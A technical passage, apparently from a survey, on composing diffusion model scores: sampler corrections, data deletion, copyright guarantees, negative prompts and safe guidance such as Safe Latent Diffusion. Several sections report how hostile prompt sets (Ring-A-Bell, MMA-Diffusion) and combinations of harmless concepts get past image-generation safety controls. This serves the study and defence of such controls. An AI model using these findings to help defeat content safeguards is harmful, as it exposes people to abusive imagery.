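Du and colleagues repair the sampler and leave the model unchanged. At each noise level they run Langevin dynamics on the summed score, so that the samples settle into the distribution that this score describes before the noise level drops. In the Gaussian example, one repeated step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \beta\,(-2x) + \sqrt{2\beta}\;z$$

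where $z$ is fresh noise of variance one. The variance now settles at ½, the correct value. The distributions at the intermediate noise levels are still not noised versions of the product, but they no longer need to be. They serve as stepping stones from pure noise to the last level, where the summed score is exact.

Composition needs few changes to an existing sampler. The sampler repeats its denoising step at one noise level, with the fresh noise multiplied by $\sqrt2$. It must also stop clipping unfinished images to the normal range of pixel values, because clipping gave the pictures uniform textures.

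On scenes with five cubes, each at a requested position, the share of correct images rose from 57.4% with ordinary sampling to 62.3% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of Langevin dynamics that gives each sample momentum. With guidance from an ImageNet classifier, the share of images showing the requested class rose much more, from 18.64% with ordinary sampling to 89.93% with the repeated steps. Dhariwal and Nichol had needed a guidance scale of 10 to make such a classifier effective, so large scales may help partly by compensating for a faulty sampler.

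The better samplers can take five times as long. Du and colleagues also ruled out the extra computation as the reason for the improvement. In two dimensions, an ordinary sampler using the same number of network evaluations still matched the product far less well. Their method fails when the two distributions do not overlap, because no image then satisfies both.

Each repeated step has a finite size, which adds a small error. Statisticians remove this error with an accept-or-reject rule that compares the density at the proposed and current points. Du and colleagues used networks that output a log-density, which let them apply this rule and reach 72.7% on the five cubes, but such networks need twice the memory and computation. Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *MCMC-Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, apply a similar rule to ordinary diffusion models.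 They estimate the difference in log-density by adding up the score along a path between the two points. They found relative gains of similar size without retraining.

Yu and Gao (2025), in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores*, check the finished picture instead. They add noise to it and compare the network's predictions of that noise with and without being given a concept. If naming the concept makes the prediction more accurate, the picture probably contains it. Every concept has to pass this test for "and", but only one for "or". A sampler can discard pictures that fail and generate new ones. The check can reuse predictions from the sampling run, so it adds almost no computation to composable diffusion.

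### When summed scores are exactly right

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*, give a condition under which ordinary sampling needs no correction. Their goal is what they call projective composition, a distribution that matches each model in the aspect that model is supposed to control, such as the pixels around one location. Such a distribution can include pictures with two objects even if each model only produces pictures with one, whereas a strict product would rule them out.

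Their construction uses a background distribution $p_b$ and adds each concept's difference from it:

$$s(x) = s_b(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl[s_i(x) - s_b(x)\bigr]$$

The composed score is exact under two conditions. First, the coordinates of the image split into separate groups, one for each concept and one for the rest, and these groups are independent of one another in the background distribution. Second, each concept changes the distribution of only its own group and keeps that group independent of the others. The composed score is then exact at every noise level, because the noise also acts on each coordinate separately.

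For example, suppose the background has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One concept moves the mean of the first coordinate to −1, and the other moves the mean of the second to 1. At the noise level used above, their scores differ from the background score by $(-0.71,\,0)$ and $(0,\,0.71)$. Adding both differences to the background score gives the score of a distribution centred on $(-0.71,\,0.71)$ with variance 1, which is the correctly noised target. The earlier Gaussians broke the condition because both concepts acted on the same coordinate.

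Images of a single object at a fixed place on an otherwise empty background nearly meet the condition. Each difference changes only the pixels near its object, so a sampler can place several objects in one scene even though no training image contained more than one. Shadows and overlaps keep the condition from holding exactly, and results worsened as Bradley and colleagues added more objects, up to nine.

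The same models failed when the background was the unconditional distribution, in which one object stands at a random place. Combining many objects often produced none, probably because "an object here" also implied "nothing anywhere else" in those training pictures, so each concept made the other objects less likely. Most work on composition uses the unconditional model as the background. This works better when the training scenes hold several objects, which fits the results of Liu and colleagues on CLEVR.

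For text prompts, the groups are abstract features instead of pixels. In Stable Diffusion XL, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat", because an animal and its hat can vary separately. "Photo of a dog" and "photo of a horse" both determine the main subject, and combining them gave unexpected results. Bradley and colleagues prove that the composed distribution is still correct if the concepts separate in some hidden feature space. However, ordinary sampling may fail to reach that distribution, and in one experiment a more sophisticated sampler did not help.

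### Combinations that are rare in the training data

All these results assume accurate scores. Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, tested what happens when the network learns its scores from examples that hardly ever include the requested combination. They ran the same experiment with exact and with learned scores to separate the sampler's errors from errors in the scores. To correct the sampler, they ran many samples in parallel, weighted each by how well it fitted the target, and repeatedly copied the good ones and dropped the bad.

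The table gives the distance between the generated samples and the true target for two-dimensional Gaussians, so lower is better. The corrected runs used 256 parallel samples, and the learned scores came from 10,000 training examples.

| Target combination | Exact scores | Exact, corrected | Learned scores | Learned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, independent concepts | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
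| Common, overlapping concepts | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Rare, independent concepts | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 2.82 |
| Rare, overlapping concepts | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 2.83 |

The correction worked as intended with exact scores. With learned scores, it increased the error several times over for rare combinations, because the scores were wrong there and the weights that depended on them favoured the wrong samples.

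Generated pictures of rooms showed a similar pattern. A couch and a wall painting occupy different parts of a room, and the model usually combined them well if it had trained on pictures with both. But a couch and a coffee table both need space on the same floor. When training pictures rarely showed both, the model never generated them together, and its pictures were badly warped. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that no change to the sampler alone can efficiently solve such cases for a standard diffusion model. They proved their formulas only for Gaussians and did not test models designed for composition.

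### Component models that a provider can drop

It is difficult to remove the influence of a few images from a single network trained on all the data. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2023), in *Training Data Protection with Compositional Diffusion Models*, divide the data into parts and train a separate component on each. If the owner of some data withdraws permission, the provider deletes the component trained on it. If only a few images must be removed, the provider retrains the affected component without them. The provider can also use different sets of components for different customers, depending on their access rights.

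The combined model should behave like one trained on all the data, so it has to sample from a mixture of the components' distributions. Golatkar and colleagues get the weight for each component from a small classifier that estimates which part of the data a noisy image came from. When the image is mostly noise, all components get similar weights. As the image takes shape, the weight shifts towards the component whose data it resembles. A mixture also avoids the problem of rare combinations, because each image only has to be one that at least one component has learned to make.

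The tests used pictures of pets, birds and cars. The average FID was 5.93 for a single model and 6.54 for eight components, about 10% worse. Averaging the eight scores without the classifier gave an FID of 19.20. The drawbacks are additional parameters and slower sampling, because several components may have to run at each step.

The guarantee covers the model's weights. After a deletion, no remaining component has learned anything from the deleted part of the data, so no prompt can recover it from them, even if someone downloads the reduced model. The guarantee does not cover copies of an image in another part of the data, or the data used to train the pre-trained models on which Golatkar and colleagues built their components. Deleting data is also not the same as removing a concept. If a provider drops the component trained on one artist's pictures, the model can still imitate the artist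 from pictures elsewhere in the data.

### A copyright guarantee from two models

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses a product-like combination to prevent copying. Under United States law, an infringement claim must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. They call a model near access-free if, for every prompt, it is at most $2^k$ times as likely as the safe model to produce any given output.

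To build such a model, they split the training data into two halves so that each protected work appears in only one, and train models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on the halves. For a prompt $c$, the combined model is

$$p(x\mid c) = \frac{\min\{q_1(x\mid c),\,q_2(x\mid c)\}}{Z(c)}$$

Suppose each half-model reproduces a different memorised work half of the time and otherwise draws from a distribution that both have learned. Neither model produces the other's memorised work, so the minimum of their two probabilities is zero for both works. The combined model therefore draws only from the shared distribution and never copies either work.

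In general, let $d$ be the total variation distance between the two half-models for this prompt, a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. If $q_W$ is the half-model that never saw the work $W$, then

$$p(\text{similar to } W\mid c) \le \frac{q_W(\text{similar to } W\mid c)}{1-d}$$

If $d$ is 0.5 and the half-model accidentally produces something similar once in a billion images, the combined model does so at most twice in a billion. As $d$ approaches 1, the bound becomes useless.

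For diffusion models, the minimum is hard to compute. Vyas and colleagues also prove a somewhat weaker guarantee for the geometric mean $\sqrt{q_1q_2}$, whose score is the average of the two scores. Golatkar and colleagues therefore state that averaging the scores of their components gives this protection. But averaging has a similar flaw to summing, because the averaged score is correct without noise and in pure noise but generally wrong at the noise levels in between. For two Gaussians with variances of 0.1 and 10, formulas from Soiffer and colleagues give a variance of about 0.2 for the geometric mean but 1 for the deterministic sampler's output, so the theorem does not apply to that output.

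Even when the guarantee holds, it covers one prompt at a time. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy it with an arbitrarily small $k$ and still let someone with ordinary access reconstruct the whole training set over many prompts, because each answer can leak a little. He also constructs a model that returns a work word for word when the prompt contains only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Cohen designed these models to show such failures, and he accepts that the method may still be useful in many natural settings.

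Splitting the data correctly is also hard, because a protected work that appears in both halves loses its protection, and large web collections contain many copies and adaptations. Cohen proposes a different guarantee, which protects users who would be unlikely to copy a work if the model had never seen it. He proves that differentially private training, which adds randomness so that no single training item changes the model much, provides this guarantee. This proof, too, requires that each protected work contribute to at most one item in the data.

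### Harm from harmless concepts

Composition also creates a problem for safety controls. A child and a glass of wine are both acceptable subjects, but a provider may not want pictures of a child drinking wine. A control that checks concepts one by one misses this, because neither concept is blocked on its own.

Filtering the training data helps only in part. GLIDE's developers had trained it to avoid generating people, and Liu and colleagues found that composition could not make it generate them. Removing a concept from the data blocks every combination that needs it, including the harmless ones. Removing only the pictures that show two concepts together is less reliable, because concepts that act on separate parts of an image can combine without any joint examples, as the objects on an empty background did.

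Pushing the score away from a combination of concepts also makes images with only one of the concepts less likely. Composable diffusion assumes that the concepts are independent, so the probability that an image shows both a child and wine is the product of the two separate probabilities. Suppose that each is 0.9 when the concept is visible and 0.01 when it is not. An image of a child without wine then has a joint probability of 0.009, and an image with neither has 0.0001. Subtracting the combination's score divides the image density by this joint probability, which makes the harmless image of the child 90 times less likely relative to the image with neither. Multiplying the density by the probability that the combination is absent would treat the two images almost equally, with factors of 0.991 and 0.9999, but a sum of the two concepts' scores with fixed weights cannot reproduce that multiplication.

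A developer can also try to change the weights so that the model no longer draws the combination. Tests of such an edit have to check that the model can still draw each concept alone, because a model that can't draw children at all would also produce no pictures of children drinking wine.

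## Negation: three meanings of "not" and the negative prompt

"Not" can mean three different things in image generation. A user can write the word in the prompt and leave the text encoder to interpret it. A sampler can subtract the score of the unwanted concept, which divides the image density by the density of that concept. The third meaning, and the one users usually want, is the complement, which is every image without the concept, in the same proportions as before. Someone who asks for a street without cars expects the model's ordinary streets, except those with cars. Negative prompts, the usual tool for keeping something out of a picture, perform the division, and the result can be far from the complement.

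### The word "not" in a prompt

Text encoders handle negation poorly. Koulischer and colleagues give the example of the prompt "A gentleman with a cane from the 1800s without a mustache", for which Stable Diffusion almost always draws a man with a moustache. A provider that added "no nudity" to every prompt could therefore introduce the nudity it wanted to avoid.

The common remedy is a negative prompt, entered in a second text box, that names what the image should not contain. In this example, the user would enter "a mustache" as the negative prompt. The sampler treats both texts the same way but reverses the sign of the negative prompt's contribution, so the encoder never has to process a negation.

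### From user practice to a formula

The 2020 paper on energy-based models by Du, Li and Mordatch expressed "not" as division by a power of a concept's density. Users of Stable Diffusion later made negative prompts popular, mostly to improve their pictures. Max Woolf's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* (2022) describes how familiar tricks, such as adding the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, stopped working after version 2.0 replaced the text encoder, while negative prompts worked very well. One example asked for a cyberpunk forest by Salvador Dalí, with "trees, green" as the negative prompt.

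Three noise predictions can enter the formula. Write $\epsilon_\varnothing$ for the prediction with an empty prompt, $\epsilon_c$ for the one with the user's prompt and $\epsilon_n$ for the one with the negative prompt. The first version below uses all three, and the second, more common version puts the negative prompt where classifier-free guidance has the empty one:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n) \qquad\qquad \hat\epsilon = \epsilon_n + w\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n)$$

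If the three predictions for one pixel value are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, then at a scale of 3 the first version gives 0.5 and the second gives 0.7. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) explain in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* that the second version became the default because it needs only two network runs per step. Practitioners had found that it gave similar pictures at a slightly different scale. Some models that generate in a few steps have no usable second prediction, so negative prompts do not work on them.

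The three-prediction version has a clear interpretation at any single noise level. It multiplies the image density by a power of the odds that the image fits the prompt rather than the negative prompt:

$$p(x)\left[\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(n\mid x)}\right]^{w}$$

The common version of the negative prompt corresponds to $p(x\mid c)^{w}/p(x\mid n)^{w-1}$. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the prompt has a weight of 7.5 and the negative prompt a weight of −6.5. Users can't strengthen the negative prompt without strengthening the prompt too.

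### When the prompt resembles the negative prompt

The two versions differ most when the prompt and the negative prompt produce similar predictions. The difference $\epsilon_c - \epsilon_n$ then shrinks towards zero, leaving only the first term. In the three-prediction version, that term is the unconditional prediction, which leads to an ordinary image, but in the common version it is $\epsilon_n$, which leads to the unwanted concept. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (Jain, Shibuya and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure guidance collapse.

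During sampling with a negative prompt against nudity, the measured distance between the two predictions was below 1.0 with a probability of 0.39 for hostile prompts and 0.10 for harmless ones. The predictions can be this close even when a hostile prompt contains none of the words in the negative prompt.

Jain and colleagues also tested the common version as a safety control on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They assumed a tester who can send the model any prompt but can't access its weights. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced the forbidden content, according to automatic detectors. Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are published collections of hostile prompts.

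| Test prompts | No control | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| I2P, nudity | 17.8% | 0.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell, nudity (three variants) | 85–94% | 18–35% |
| MMA-Diffusion, nudity | 95.7% | 44.4% |
| Ring-A-Bell, violence | 99.6% | 94.8% |

The negative prompt worked well on the real user prompts of I2P, much less well on hostile prompts for nudity, and hardly at all on those for violence. It made ordinary pictures only slightly worse, raising FID from 16.71 to 18.33. The violence detector is unreliable, so the figures for violence are rough.

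Jain and colleagues combined the three-prediction version with a correction that acts when the two predictions are close. The combination reduced the rates to 1–2% on Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts, 16.6% on MMA-Diffusion and 50% for violence. Because the method changes two things at once, these results don't show how much the choice of formula contributed.

### Dividing by the unwanted concept

Even when the two predictions stay far apart, division produces something other than the complement. Suppose again that an image is a single number. The data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$, and the unwanted concept follows $N(2,1)$. Dividing the first density by the square root of the second gives

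$$\frac{p(x)}{\sqrt{q(x)}} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{(x-2)^2}{4}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x+2)^2}{4}\right)$$

which is $N(-2,2)$. Suppose the user counts every value above 1 as showing the concept. The complement is then the part of the original bell curve below 1, and its mean is −0.29. Division moves the mean to −2. It does reduce the share of values above 1 from 16% to under 2%, but half of the samples now lie below −2, where only about 2% of the data were. Learned scores can be inaccurate in such sparse regions.

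The push points in the right direction but has the wrong strength. Subtracting half of the concept's score adds $(x-2)/2$ to the score of the data. This push is zero at $x=2$, the centre of the unwanted concept, and −3 at $x=-4$, where there is nothing left to avoid. The concept's score pulls more strongly the further $x$ is from the centre, so when it is subtracted, the push also grows with distance.

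Division can also fail to define any distribution. If the unwanted concept has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the same calculation gives

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2}{2}+(x-2)^2\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{x^2}{2}-4x+4\right)$$

This grows without limit in both directions, so no constant can make it integrate to one. A narrow concept is more realistic, because pictures of one thing vary less than pictures in general. Even with a variance of 1, dividing by the full density instead of its square root gives $\exp(2-2x)$, which also can't be normalized.

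Koulischer and colleagues note that the problem is worst at low noise. A good classifier should then assign many images zero probability of showing the concept, and dividing by zero makes their density infinite. A sampler still returns a picture because it takes a finite number of steps, but there is no target distribution for it to sample from. They also caution that failures in one dimension may be less severe in many dimensions, and that negative prompts are useful in practice.

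A test by Desai and Vasconcelos shows how division differs from the complement. They left the prompt empty and entered a description as the negative prompt. When the description was of a woman in a black dress on a red carpet with a ring on her finger, Stable Diffusion generated a white house with a garage and a lawn. The complement of that description includes women in blue dresses and women without rings, but division favours images that are as unlike the description as possible.

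They then used a caption of the house as the negative prompt for the original description. The new picture showed the woman, her hands and the ring more accurately. In wider tests, the method also improved CLIP scores and human ratings. Negative prompts that seem natural to people are less reliable. For an airplane standing on a runway, adding "flying" as a negative prompt helped with only some starting noises.

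### Dynamic negative guidance

Koulischer and colleagues derive a rule that aims at the complement directly. Let $p$ be the probability that the noised image $x$ belongs to the unwanted concept $n$. The complement multiplies the image density by $1-p$ instead of dividing it by $p$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the logarithm of this factor is

$$\nabla_x \log(1-p) = -\frac{\nabla_x\, p}{1-p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_x \log p$$

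Bayes' rule turns the last gradient into a difference of two scores, as it did for classifier-free guidance. The guided score is therefore

$$\tilde s_t(x) = s_t(x) - \lambda\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl[s_t(x\mid n) - s_t(x)\bigr]$$

where $\lambda$ is a base scale that the developer chooses. Ordinary negative guidance has the same form without the factor $p/(1-p)$. The table compares how division and the complement change an image's density, and gives the factor for the dynamic rule.

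| Probability $p$ of the unwanted concept | Division, $1/p$ | Complement, $1-p$ | Factor $p/(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 9 |

An image that almost certainly lacks the concept gets practically no push, while one that probably shows it gets a strong push.

The rule works on the mixture of two Gaussians from the previous section. The means are −1 and 1, both variances are 1, and the Gaussian at 1 is the unwanted concept. At $x=1$, the mixture's score is −0.24, the unwanted score is 0 and $p$ is 0.88, so the factor is 7.4. The guided score is $-0.24 - 7.4\times0.24$, which is −2 up to rounding and matches the score of the wanted Gaussian.

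At $x=-1$, the centre of the wanted Gaussian, the correct score is 0. The mixture's score there is 0.24 and the unwanted score is 2. The dynamic rule multiplies the difference between them by 0.135 and subtracts the result from the mixture's score, which gives $0.24 - 0.135\times1.76$, or about 0. A constant scale of 1 gives −1.52, which pushes the sample away from the centre.

With $\lambda=1$ the rule is Bayes' rule for the condition "not $n$", so it is correct at every noise level if the scores and $p$ are exact. Larger values of $\lambda$ bring back the error that affects ordinary guidance.

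The difficulty is that a diffusion model does not output $p$. Koulischer and colleagues estimate it during sampling by comparing two forecasts of the next noised image. Let $\mu$ be the forecast from the unconditional prediction, $\mu_n$ the forecast from the prediction for the unwanted concept, and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance of the fresh noise. After each step,

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu\rVert^2 - \lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_n\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}$$

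If the new image lies closer to the forecast for the unwanted concept, $p$ rises. For example, with squared distances of 0.52 and 0.50 and a variance of 0.01, $\ln p$ grows by 1, so $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.027.

In practice, the decreases in the estimate are much larger than the increases. Compared with a model trained on everything, a model trained only on cats makes much worse forecasts for a truck but only slightly better ones for a cat. Koulischer and colleagues therefore shrink each update to about a fifth of its size, add a small upward bias and keep the estimate within fixed limits.

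The first experiments tested the method by removing one class from models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each guided an unconditional model away from a second model trained only on the forbidden class. A classifier counted how many forbidden images remained and how evenly the other classes appeared. FID compared 10,240 generated images with training images from the other classes.

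They repeated this for four digits and for airplanes, cars, birds and cats. At settings that left very few forbidden images, the dynamic method kept the other classes more balanced and had a better FID than ordinary negative guidance in every case. It also did better than Safe Latent Diffusion, a safety term that a provider adds during sampling. With airplanes, though, Safe Latent Diffusion had a better FID at a weak setting that reduced the share of images showing airplanes from 10% to 3%.

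The dynamic method did not produce the exact complement either. When removing zeros from MNIST, it generated too many ones and sevens, which look least like a zero, and too few twos and fives. Division causes the same kind of distortion.

The test on Stable Diffusion 2 was much smaller, with five prompts whose images usually include objects the prompt doesn't name, such as eggs and sausages in an English breakfast. For each prompt, Koulischer and colleagues tried a related negative prompt ("egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"). A good method should change the picture only when the negative prompt is related.

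They used CLIP to measure how similar each picture remained to the one made without a negative prompt, then subtracted the similarity in the related case from that in the unrelated case. Across the five prompts, this difference averaged 0.052 for the dynamic method and 0.012 for an ordinary negative prompt. The ordinary negative prompt "kids playing football" also removed all the people from a medieval feast, probably because of the word "kids".

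These results show that the dynamic method disturbs unrelated pictures less, but not how reliably it removes an object, because nobody checked the pictures with an object detector. Koulischer and colleagues also adjusted the settings for each prompt, which a provider could not do for millions of users. Raising the base scale does not always strengthen the effect, so the method gives the developer less direct control.

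### When a negative prompt takes effect

The right strength also depends on the sampling step. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded cross-attention maps from Stable Diffusion 2 over 30 steps. These maps show which parts of the picture each word influences most. In a woman's portrait, the map for "glasses" covered her head within the first four steps when the word was in the prompt, but not until the eighth step when it was in the negative prompt.

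The delay follows from the formula. At each step, the network makes the two predictions separately from the same noised image, and the formula combines them only by subtraction. The negative prompt for glasses therefore can't act on the face until the positive prompt has produced one. Averaged over ten prompt pairs and ten starting noises, the influence of nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about the fifth step. The influence of adjectives such as "ugly" became steady only at around the tenth step, when there was an object for them to describe.

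Ban and colleagues think the negative prediction removes an object by cancelling the part of the positive prediction that would form it. In their examples, a potted plant disappeared when the negative prompt's attention reached it between steps 4 and 7. Another object stayed because the attention didn't reach it until step 8, when its shape was already almost complete.

A negative prompt applied early can even add the object it is meant to exclude. In one case, the model drew a person without glasses when given no negative prompt. When Ban and colleagues applied "glasses" as a negative prompt during only the first three steps, the finished picture contained glasses. They call this reverse activation.

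In their explanation, subtracting an object's pattern from a plain, empty area of the picture leaves an imprint with the same outline, much as adding the pattern would. The network then treats the imprint as the beginning of the object, and its positive prediction starts to develop it. The negative prompt cancels this development if it stays on, but if it stops after a few steps, the positive prediction completes the object.

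Tests with five prompt pairs directly support part of this explanation, because the negative prompt increased the share of the object's pattern in the positive prediction. The evidence that the prediction then "carries on" is weaker. Ban and colleagues found that predictions at neighbouring steps were up to 99.5% similar, but the noised images at those steps are also nearly identical, so we would expect similar predictions anyway.

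They used the findings to remove objects with less damage to the rest of the picture. In one example, a negative prompt that started at the first step had to stay on for about ten steps, while one that started at the sixth needed only about four. After step 11, a negative prompt could no longer remove the object. They therefore chose steps 5 to 15 and tested this window on 1,000 captions from each of six datasets, with five starting noises per caption.

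According to GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, the shorter window removed the object in 54% of cases, compared with 63% when the negative prompt was active throughout. Human judges reported higher rates, 65% and 80%. The shorter window also kept the picture closer to the original in about 83% of GPT-4V's comparisons. Someone editing a picture may accept fewer removals in exchange for that, but even the higher rates would leave a safety control with many failures on captions not written to defeat it.

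### Signed Rectified Flow

Dynamic negative guidance removes part of a single distribution. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, allow any wanted distribution $\pi^+$ and any unwanted distribution $\pi^-$, even if the two overlap or come from different models. Rectified flow is the kind of flow matching that uses the straight path between noise and image described earlier, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 works this way. The method aims at the signed target

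$$\pi^{\text{sign}}(x) = (1+\alpha)\,\pi^+(x) - \alpha\,\pi^-(x), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

This subtracts densities, whereas subtracting scores divides one density by another. The target adds up to one, but it can be negative where the unwanted distribution is much denser than the wanted one. With $\alpha=1$, a point where $\pi^+$ is 0.3 and $\pi^-$ is 0.1 has a signed density of 0.5, while a point with the values reversed has −0.1. Nobody can sample from a negative density, so the sampler must avoid such points.

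The corresponding velocity again has the form of guidance. Let $r = \pi^-/\pi^+$ be the ratio of the two densities at the current noise level. Then

$$v = v^+ + \frac{\alpha r}{(1+\alpha)-\alpha r}\,(v^+ - v^-)$$

With $\alpha=1$, the scale multiplying the difference is 0.05 at a ratio of 0.1, 1 at a ratio of 1 and 9 at a ratio of 1.8. It grows without limit as the ratio approaches 2, where the signed density reaches zero. If $\pi^+$ is the whole data distribution and $\alpha$ equals the odds of the unwanted concept in the data, the scale becomes $p/(1-p)$, so dynamic negative guidance with $\lambda=1$ is a special case.

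The method divides the possible images into three regions. The sampler never enters the negative region. In the reachable region, it produces images with exactly the signed density. A buffer region lies between the two, where the signed density is positive but the sampler produces nothing. The buffer exists because probabilities must add up to one. If the negative region holds a total of −0.2, the positive part of the target adds up to 1.2, and the sampler has to leave out 0.2 of it. The sampler therefore misses some acceptable images, and there is no general formula for which ones.

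Liao and colleagues prove this behaviour from how the velocity changes near the boundary, where the flow of signed density points towards the positive side. The velocity is this flow divided by the signed density, so the push away from the boundary grows without limit as the density approaches zero.

The proof assumes that both distributions have finite means, both flows start from the same Gaussian noise, and the signed density and its flow change smoothly. It also assumes that almost every path stays bounded and avoids points where the signed density and its gradient are both zero, such as where a negative region first forms. The theorem covers every moment before the end of sampling, but not the finished image, because the final distributions may not be smooth.

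The guarantee that samples never enter the negative region also assumes exact velocities, an exact ratio and infinitely small steps. A real sampler has none of these. Liao and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier trained on noised images or by tracking it along the sampling path, and they can cap the scale. The guarantee does not carry over to this practical version.

Even the ideal version excludes only images for which $\pi^-$ is more than $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ times as dense as $\pi^+$. This threshold is 2 for $\alpha=1$ and stays above 1 however large $\alpha$ becomes. If the supposedly safe distribution still produces some images with the unwanted concept, such as nudity, the method can leave some of them in place.

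For the safety test on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Liao and colleagues trained two small sets of additional weights on the same unsafe prompts, one to produce safe images and the other to produce unsafe ones. On hostile prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the attack success rate fell from 15.19% to 6.33%, and a toxicity score fell from 0.180 to 0.125. CLIP and aesthetic scores on ordinary captions stayed about the same.

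The test used a fixed, published set of prompts, so it does not show how well the method works against prompts optimised to defeat it. Like other controls in the sampling code, the method offers no protection against someone who downloads the model.

The same method can reduce the copying of training images. The unwanted distribution is then the training set, for which the velocity has an exact formula, so the second branch needs no training. On ImageNet, Liao and colleagues selected the 600 starting noises per class that led to the closest copies and generated those images again. For huskies, $\alpha=1$ kept the closest copies almost as far from the training images as a strong setting of SPELL did. SPELL is an earlier method that pushes samples away from individual reference images. The FID on ordinary samples was 2.03, compared with 7.41 for SPELL.

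## Safe guidance: pushing images away from harm during sampling

If a provider uses the negative prompt as its safety control, users can no longer use it themselves, and it pushes on the whole image even when nothing harmful is forming. Safe guidance is the provider's own push against unsafe content during sampling. Most versions try to apply it only where and when it is needed.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

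The best-known version is *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). At each step, the network makes three noise predictions from the same unfinished image. Two are the usual ones, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ with an empty prompt and $\epsilon_c$ with the user's prompt. The third, $\epsilon_S$, uses a safety text written by the provider. The default text lists 20 kinds of content, including hate, nudity, blood, drug use and weapons. The sampler combines the predictions as

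$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w\,\bigl[(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) - g\bigr], \qquad g = m\,(\epsilon_S - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Without $g$, this is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The factor $m$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. With $d = \epsilon_c - \epsilon_S$ at that position, it is

$$m = \begin{cases}\min(1,\;a\,|d|) & \text{if } d < \kappa\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

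The threshold $\kappa$ decides where the push acts, and $a$ sets how quickly it reaches full strength. (The published formula has a maximum in place of the minimum, but the text describes a cap.)

In this example, $\kappa = 0.01$, $a = 1{,}000$ and the guidance scale is 3. If the unconditional prediction for one latent value is 0.2 and the prompt's prediction is 0.5, ordinary guidance gives 1.1. A safety prediction of 0.4 leaves this result unchanged because $d = 0.1$ exceeds the threshold. If the safety prediction is 0.6, $d = -0.1$ and the factor reaches its cap of 1, so the result is $0.2 + 3\,(0.3-0.4) = -0.1$.

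Two further settings control the timing. During a warm-up period, the sampler applies no safety term, so the composition of the picture can form as usual. Momentum then strengthens pushes that keep pointing the same way. The sampler keeps a running average $v$ of past safety terms and adds a share $s$ of it to the current one:

$$g = m\,(\epsilon_S-\epsilon_\varnothing) + s\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = b\,v + (1-b)\,g$$

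The number $b$ sets how slowly the average changes. If the basic push stays constant, the total approaches $1/(1-s)$ times that push, or double at $s=0.5$. The average builds up during the warm-up, so a picture that heads towards harmful content early gets a strong correction as soon as the warm-up ends.

Schramowski and colleagues propose four settings, for runs of about 50 steps. The FID values are for ordinary captions.

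| Setting | Warm-up steps | $a$ | Threshold $\kappa$ | Momentum share $s$ | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safe guidance | – | – | – | – | 14.43 |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 15.81 |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 16.90 |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 18.28 |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 18.76 |

The weak setting usually removed superficial blood splatter but not severe injuries, and it could leave nudity in oil paintings. The medium setting tended to turn a nude into a figure in a bikini, and the stronger settings added more clothing.

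If the factor is 1 everywhere and there is no momentum, the formula becomes $\epsilon_\varnothing + w(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_S)$, the three-prediction version of a negative prompt. Safe guidance therefore differs from a negative prompt in its threshold and timing. Both differences nearly disappear at the maximum setting, which has no warm-up and pushes almost everywhere, and Schramowski and colleagues found that this setting often behaved much like a negative prompt.

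### I2P and the results by category

Schramowski and colleagues built I2P to measure how often real prompts lead to harmful pictures. They chose seven categories of inappropriate content and described them with 26 keywords and phrases. They searched for each one on Lexica, a public collection of Stable Diffusion pictures and their prompts, and collected the prompts from the top 250 results. Lexica ranks pictures by their CLIP similarity to the search words, so a prompt could qualify without containing the keyword. Finally, they removed duplicates.

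A standard text classifier rated only 1.5% of these prompts as toxic, and a prompt's toxicity correlated weakly (0.22) with how harmful its pictures were. Blocking bad words would therefore miss most of the harmful pictures.

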